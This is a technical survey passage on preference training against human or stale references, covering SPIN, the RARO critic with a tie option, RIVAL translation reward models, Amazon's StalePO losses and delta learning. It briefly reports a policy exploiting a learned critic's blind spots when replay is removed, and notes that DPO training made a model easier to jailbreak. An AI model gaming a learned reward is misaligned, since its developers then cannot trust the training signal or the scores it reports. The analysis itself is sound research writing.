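Li, Zhou and colleagues addressed a related fault in SPIN, which, like DPO on close pairs, often lowers the probability of the target text along with that of the rejected one. Their method multiplies the target's implied score by 6 when it is zero or below, so that the loss pushes harder to raise it. The method also uses texts from the three latest versions of the model. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached 66.1 in the third round, against 64.8 for SPIN, then fell to 65.8 in the fourth. They acknowledge that the quality of the fine-tuning data limits the result.

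### A critic that can declare a tie

RARO, a method from Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, puts a reasoning critic in place of the implied scores. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer next to the expert's, without labels, reasons about both and then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. One language model plays both parts, and reinforcement learning trains it on both at once. These were the rewards for mathematics:

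| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

An earlier design had the critic read one answer at a time and classify it as the expert's or the policy's. This works while the policy's answers are visibly worse, but it gets harder as they improve because the critic has no other answer to compare them with. Once they match the expert's, the critic can only guess. It may then give two equally good policy answers rewards of 1 and 0, and training pushes the policy towards whichever answer happened to get the 1.

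A side-by-side comparison gives the critic more information, but at parity it would still have to guess if it couldn't declare a tie. If ties are allowed, the critic does better by declaring one whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. At parity it would always declare a tie, and the policy would earn 0.6 for every answer. The algorithm learns from differences between the rewards for several answers to the same question, so equal rewards would leave the policy unchanged. Tie labels in fixed data have a different effect, because they pull the two answers' scores together.

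Cai and colleagues tested each part on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay of earlier answers | 35.4% |

For comparison, supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7% and reinforcement learning with a real answer checker reached 50.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point difference for the tie option could be chance. The evidence for replay is stronger. Half of the critic's training pairs came from a store of the policy's past answers, and without them the policy could return to old exploits that the critic no longer detected. Without replay, the critic's reward swung widely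 after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually declared ties by default.

A tie therefore need not mean equal quality. The critic that gave verdicts without reasoning also declared a tie every time, and the policy learned nothing. Even in the full method, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%. The references were correct final answers, and the policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so in many of those ties the critic probably failed to catch a wrong answer. A developer who takes a high tie rate to mean that the policy has matched its references could stop training much too early.

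The same paper provides a useful test of repeated source labels. As a baseline, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with labels that always preferred the expert's answer to the policy's newest one. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers, accuracy was 40.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 40.4%, 32.5% and 32.2% after the first, second and third rounds of DPO. A puzzle can have several solutions, so a correct expression that differed from the expert's was still labelled as rejected. This could explain the decline, although the researchers don't examine it. Accuracy was 54.4% with RARO, whose critic could label two correct expressions a tie.

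### Human poems as references

Poetry is the only one of the three RARO tasks with human references. The researchers took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also compared the policy's poems with the originals on 256 held-out prompts. The 7-billion-parameter RARO policy won 25.0% of the comparisons, up from 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter RARO policy won 7.8%.

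The human poems were still well ahead, so this experiment doesn't show what RARO does once its poems are as good as the human ones. The human poems also had an advantage, because GPT-5 wrote each prompt to fit an existing poem and then judged partly on how well each poem fitted the prompt.

Training was less stable on poetry than on mathematics, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may come to rely on temporary quirks of the policy, or that the task allows many equally good styles. The tie reward may also have contributed. They set it at 0.5 for poetry, which equals the average reward for guessing, so near parity the critic would have earned no more by declaring a tie than by guessing.

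Using the critic to choose among finished answers tests whether it can rank texts written by the same policy. In a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy, its choices raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poetry, the same procedure left the win rate at 25.0%, though a separate quality score rose from 77.3 to 79.2. The critic for the 3-billion-parameter policy raised the poetry win rate from 17.2% to 21.9%. Neither poetry result is conclusive, with standard errors of about 2.6 points, so the evidence that the critic learned to recognise quality is much stronger for mathematics.

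### Retraining a translation reward model

RIVAL applies the same loop to translation. Because the frozen reward model had misdirected the policy, Li and colleagues retrain it after each round. They use the current policy's translations as the rejected texts and keep some from earlier rounds, much as RARO replays old answers. Before each retraining, they filter out pairs whose two translations are very similar. The policy then trains against the updated reward model.

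On the subtitles, GPT-4o gave the starting model's translations an average score of 3.13 and its own translations, which served as the preferred texts, 4.00. The policy scored 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after successive rounds of RIVAL, while a model trained to imitate the preferred texts scored 3.46. Retraining the reward model therefore made reinforcement learning better than imitation, which it had not been with a frozen reward model. But the policy scored lower after the third round than after the second, and it still scored below the preferred texts. Li and colleagues think that a preference alone constrains a translation model too little.

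For translations from WMT data, they gave the reward model a second task, which was to predict each translation's BLEU score. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.8 | 71.4 |
| Preferences only, rounds 1 to 3 | 33.3, 31.7, 30.1 | 69.6, 70.8, 71.9 |
| Preferences and BLEU, rounds 1 to 3 | 34.8, 38.6, 39.4 | 69.1, 69.7, 72.6 |

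With preferences alone, the translations moved away from the references' wording and scored higher on the reference-free version of COMET. The translations may have become freer and better, or the policy may have learned to produce whatever COMET scores highly. Adding BLEU kept the policy close to the references and improved both scores by the third round. This makes sense while the references are better than the policy's translations. Once the policy has caught up, BLEU would penalise a better translation for using different words.

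The similarity filter has a comparable limit because it removes only near-copies, and two equally good translations can share few words. Such pairs stay in the data with the policy's translation marked as worse, and the reward model has no tie option.

### Whether a policy can pass its references

Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the policy. Once the policy has surpassed that target, further training on it also pulls the policy back down.

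Further training can make a policy worse once it writes better than its references, most clearly in RARO. Suppose the policy writes the better text in 70% of pairs and nothing else reveals which text is the expert's. The critic receives an average reward of 0.70 for labelling the weaker text as the expert's, compared with 0.55 for calling a tie, so it learns to pick the weaker text. The policy then receives more reward for writing worse. SPIN can also undo a policy's progress. If people choose the better of two wordings 60% of the time and the policy has reached 80%, one ideal round of training at $\lambda = 1$ brings it back down to 60%.

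| Method | When the policy matches the references | When the policy is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Pushes cancel on average but leave noise | Makes wordings less likely if the policy uses them more than people do |
| T-SPIN | The third text still pushes away from the initial model | Pulls back, with some resistance from the third text |
| RARO | The critic declares ties and the policy's reward is constant | The critic is rewarded for picking the weaker text |
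| RIVAL | The filter drops near-copies and other pairs still count against the policy | The reward model learns to prefer the references' weaknesses |

These conclusions follow from the formulas, and none of the four experiments produced a policy that was demonstrably better than human references. Li and colleagues hope that more rounds would take RIVAL past the stronger translator. If that translator's texts remain the preferred ones, it is hard to see how RIVAL could surpass them except by overshooting, which would exaggerate the source cues as readily as it would raise the quality.

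This ceiling applies to the policy's distribution of texts, but not to every way of using the policy. Suppose ten translators are given the same ten words, and each mistranslates a different one. A policy that matched them exactly would make each mistake a tenth of the time, but its most likely translation of each word would be correct. A developer could therefore get better translations than the average reference by generating the most probable text instead of a random sample. This doesn't help with mistakes that most of the translators share.

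Improving the policy further requires labels that can rank its text above the references. After the fourth round of SPIN, Chen and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The average benchmark score rose by 0.89 points, compared with 0.19 in the final round of self-play. The new data also included new prompts and answers, so the gain can't all be credited to the judgments, and a benchmark average doesn't show whether the policy surpassed its references.

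Chen and colleagues suggest a target that changes during training. In the simplest version, a judge would compare the policy's text with the reference after each round and keep the better one as the new reference. The references would then improve with the policy as long as the judge could tell which text was better.

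## Using older references that are better in only a few respects

A set of human texts can be worse overall than the current model's output and still be better in one or two respects. Translation companies often own such texts because they pay people to correct a system's output and keep the corrections after replacing the system with a stronger one. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) trained a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, on a collection of this kind, in which each pair consisted of an older system's draft and a person's correction of it.

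As with other post-edits, the labels in these pairs are mostly right. But the current model may already write better than the correction, which would make the correction a poor target.

### What makes a preference stale

Dhaipule and colleagues call such a preference stale and define it by quality dimension. Let $Q_k(x,y)$ be the quality of translation $y$ on dimension $k$, $y_w$ the correction, and $y_b$ the current model's own translation. The pair is stale if there is a small set of dimensions $S$ such that

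$$Q_k(x,y_w) > Q_k(x,y_b) \text{ for } k \in S, \qquad Q_k(x,y_w) < Q_k(x,y_b) \text{ for } k \notin S.$$

A dataset is stale if this holds for more than a negligible share of its pairs. Here is an invented example with scores out of 10, using the study's seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Older draft | Correction | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Fluency | 5 | 7 | 8 |
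| Terminology | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Local formats, such as dates | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Markup | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Legal compliance | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Only style belongs to $S$. A judge who compared the correction with the current model's text overall would prefer the model's, and that label would not show that the correction has better style, which is the only thing the model could learn from it. Training the model to imitate the correction would improve its style but lower the other six scores.

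### What DPO leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy moves the two texts apart, so it doesn't determine whether either text becomes more or less likely. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose writing usually scores 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the preferred text scores 8 and the other scores 6. If training makes the 8 more likely, the model may get worse even though it fits every label.

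They proposed a loss for this case that favours lowering both texts:

$$L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are DPO's implied scores for the preferred and rejected texts. The table compares the two losses at $\beta = 0.1$ for three policies that have opened the same gap.

| Change in log-probability of the correction | Change for the draft | DPO loss | Downward loss |
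|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| +10 | −5 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| −5 | −20 | 0.20 | −0.44 |

DPO gives all three policies the same loss, while the downward loss is lowest for the policy that made both texts less likely. The downward loss therefore tends to lower the likelihood of both texts, but does not guarantee it. Its gradient on the correction is zero until the draft's likelihood begins to fall.

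D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the downward loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs whose preferred texts mostly came from weaker models. Averaged over the training run, it raised the score on one version of a hard benchmark by 0.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.7. When the preferred texts were a stronger model's revisions, the downward loss lowered the score by 5.2 points. A developer therefore has to know whether the policy is better or worse than the preferred texts before choosing this loss.

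### The anchor and the per-token constraint

Probability taken from two texts has to go to others, and nothing in the downward loss ensures that those are good. StalePO therefore adds an anchor, an idea from *BAPO* (2024), which used it to stop models forgetting what they knew while learning a user's preferences. Before training, the model translates every source text once. The loss then includes

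$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

The penalty is 3 if the log-probability of the model's own translation falls from −80 to −83, and zero if it rises to −78. The downward loss starts at zero and can't go below −1, so at Amazon's anchor weight of 1, an average fall of more than 1 adds more to the total loss than the downward loss can subtract.

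The last part works word by word and comes from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). At each position in a text, it measures how far the policy's predictions for the next token have moved from the starting model's, and adds the total to the text's score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right).$$

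Training minimizes these scores, which discourages large changes in prediction. Suppose the policy cuts a token's probability tenfold and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion. The KL term is 1.85 if the starting model gave that token a 90% chance, but only 0.14 if the chance was 10%. The penalty for suppressing a token is therefore much smaller if the starting model already gave it a low probability. Dhaipule and colleagues include the term because, without it, the policy could satisfy the other two parts while concentrating its predictions on a few tokens.

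### Results for Hindi and Turkish

For English to Hindi, a classifier first picked out corrections that made the wording more conversational, turned passive sentences into active ones or fixed punctuation. That left about 24,000 pairs. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then passed or failed each of 5,000 test segments on each of the seven dimensions. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates, only the changes from the starting model in percentage points:

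| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward loss only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| DPO with per-token constraint | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downward loss and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| All three parts | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

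Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points on all seven checks together, but a loss of 3.5 points on accuracy. They estimated a fluency gain of 37.3 points, more than twice the AI judge's estimate. Both sets of estimates show that style and fluency improved and accuracy fell.

The result for the full method is therefore solid, but the explanation of why it needs every part is less certain. Each row comes from a single training run, so the difference between 7.4 and 14.9 could partly be due to chance. Removing the anchor from the full method left the model close to where it started, which is good evidence that the anchor is needed. No run combined the anchor and the per-token constraint without the downward loss, so that loss may not be necessary.

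Dhaipule and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy an expected result of stale data, since the corrections are supposed to be less accurate. But imitating the same corrections raised accuracy by 1.5 points, so they are an unlikely cause. A better explanation is that the policy overshot Amazon's style guide, which calls for everyday loanwords, such as *entar* for "enter" instead of the formal *darj*. A policy that goes too far in that direction leaves English words untranslated, and in their notes the translators attributed most of the loss to minor cases of untranslated text.

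The Turkish gain was smaller, at 4.6 points, and accuracy rose by 1.0. DPO again had almost no effect (−0.2). These 10,000 pairs were unfiltered, the model was already better at Turkish, and no translators checked the results. With so many differences, the comparison can't show how much the style filter contributed in Hindi. Measuring that would require a run on unfiltered Hindi corrections.

### When two weak texts improve a stronger model

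In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved a model with plain DPO on pairs of texts no better than what it writes itself. They propose that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to improve the model, even if imitating the better text would make it worse.

Their simplest test measured quality by the number of bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1. Pairs like these indicate whether to use more or fewer headings but not how many, which also fits the overshooting in Hindi.

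The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters answered about 265,000 prompts, and the 3-billion model's answer was always labelled as preferred. This is a source label, with the 1.5-billion model in place of the policy and the 3-billion model in place of the person. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on the pairs with DPO raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, gave 63.0.

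The average hides large differences between skills:

| Benchmark | Rejected model | Preferred model | Policy before | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 71.1 | 57.6 | 90.1 | 74.7 |

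In mathematics the preferred model was far better than the policy, so the "weak" texts weren't weak there. Instruction following is the clearest case of delta learning, because the policy gained 7 points even though both models were worse than it. In reading comprehension, a wide gap between two much weaker models barely changed the policy's score. In the last row, which is separate from the average, the preferred model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the rejected one, and the policy became easier to trick too. The Tülu 3 data also lowered that score, to 79.1, so the prompts are probably part of the cause.

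Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and is more accurate the closer it points to the true one. Training on the pairs moves the student along the difference between its two teachers, so errors that both teachers make cancel. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \, n > 0,$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines between the true direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The term $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers overlaps with the student's own errors. With many dimensions that overlap is usually small. A student that is right 80% of the time can learn from most pairs of teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. But the useful part shrinks as the student improves. For a student that is right 95%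 of the time, the same gap between teachers is worth about a fourteenth as much, and a small overlap can cancel it.

### Why the difference helped there and not under plain DPO at Amazon

In the invented scores, the correction beats the draft by 5 points on style and 1 on accuracy. Moving the model in the direction of that difference would improve both scores, even though the correction is less accurate than the current model. By this reasoning, DPO should have worked at Amazon.

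It failed because it barely changed the results. No check moved by more than about a point, and the model's BLEU score against the corrections rose only from 37.4 to 39.1. The pairs contained something to learn, since the same data produced large gains with the other losses. The amount of data also doesn't explain the failure on its own. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, used DPO on 7,473 pairs from two weaker models and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2.

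The more likely explanation is that the pairs are far from what the policy would write. The model that wrote Geng and colleagues' preferred responses was about as good as their policy on average. When they used one 11 points weaker, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.1. Amazon's corrections kept much of the older system's wording, with 55% closer to the old draft than to the new model's translation and 24% closer to the new model's. When the policy would rarely write either text in a pair, DPO can widen the gap between their probabilities without much effect on what the policy does write. The anchor adds the policy's own translations to the loss, so the policy can no longer lower the probability of both old texts by getting worse at everything. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

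Delta learning has also failed with ordinary model answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on judged answers from many models and gained 4.8 points. Pairs from one fixed larger model and one fixed smaller model changed the score by −0.1 on average. They attribute this to source cues. If one model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the other in a share $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

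$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

On school mathematics problems, formatting alone was enough to tell the outputs of one pair of models apart perfectly. This is less of a problem with corrections, because the editor keeps part of the draft, so some of its style appears in both versions.

### Keeping labels only where the human text still wins

Before using old references, a developer should check on which dimensions they still beat the current model. The blind comparison described earlier can show this if judges give a separate verdict for each dimension. Suppose the human text wins 70% of comparisons on style, 20% on accuracy and 35% overall. Labelling the human text as better overall would be wrong in 65% of pairs, but labelling it as better in style would be right in 70% and carry 0.12 bit of information per pair. A single label for the whole text can't record that the human text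 usually wins on style but loses overall, a limitation that *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes as structural.

StalePO can learn nothing from human text that isn't better on any dimension, and imitation is the better method when the text is better on all of them. When it is better on only some, the developer can keep the pairs whose main difference lies on one of those dimensions, as Amazon's classifier did for style. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from mathematical reasoning. On hard problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap on a single dimension, such as whether each step follows from the last, matched training on all 16,500, though a random 5,000 might have come close too.

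A filtered pair can still differ in other ways, and its label applies to those differences too. A cleaner option is to have a language model revise the policy's current text on the chosen dimension and change nothing else. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make minimal improvements to Llama's answers, and training on the resulting pairs raised average benchmark scores by 2.9 points. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, training with the same loss lowered the scores by 2.7 points. For stale references, the old corrections could serve as style examples for the revision, though nobody has tested that combination.

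Whichever method the developer chooses, the trained model needs separate checks on the dimensions that the labels leave out, as the accuracy loss in Hindi shows. Measuring similarity to the old references can't replace these checks. The full StalePO model passed far more checks than the model that imitated Amazon's corrections, but it had the lowest BLEU score against those corrections, 36.4, while the imitating model had the highest, 45.8. A developer who relied on BLEU would have kept the imitating model.
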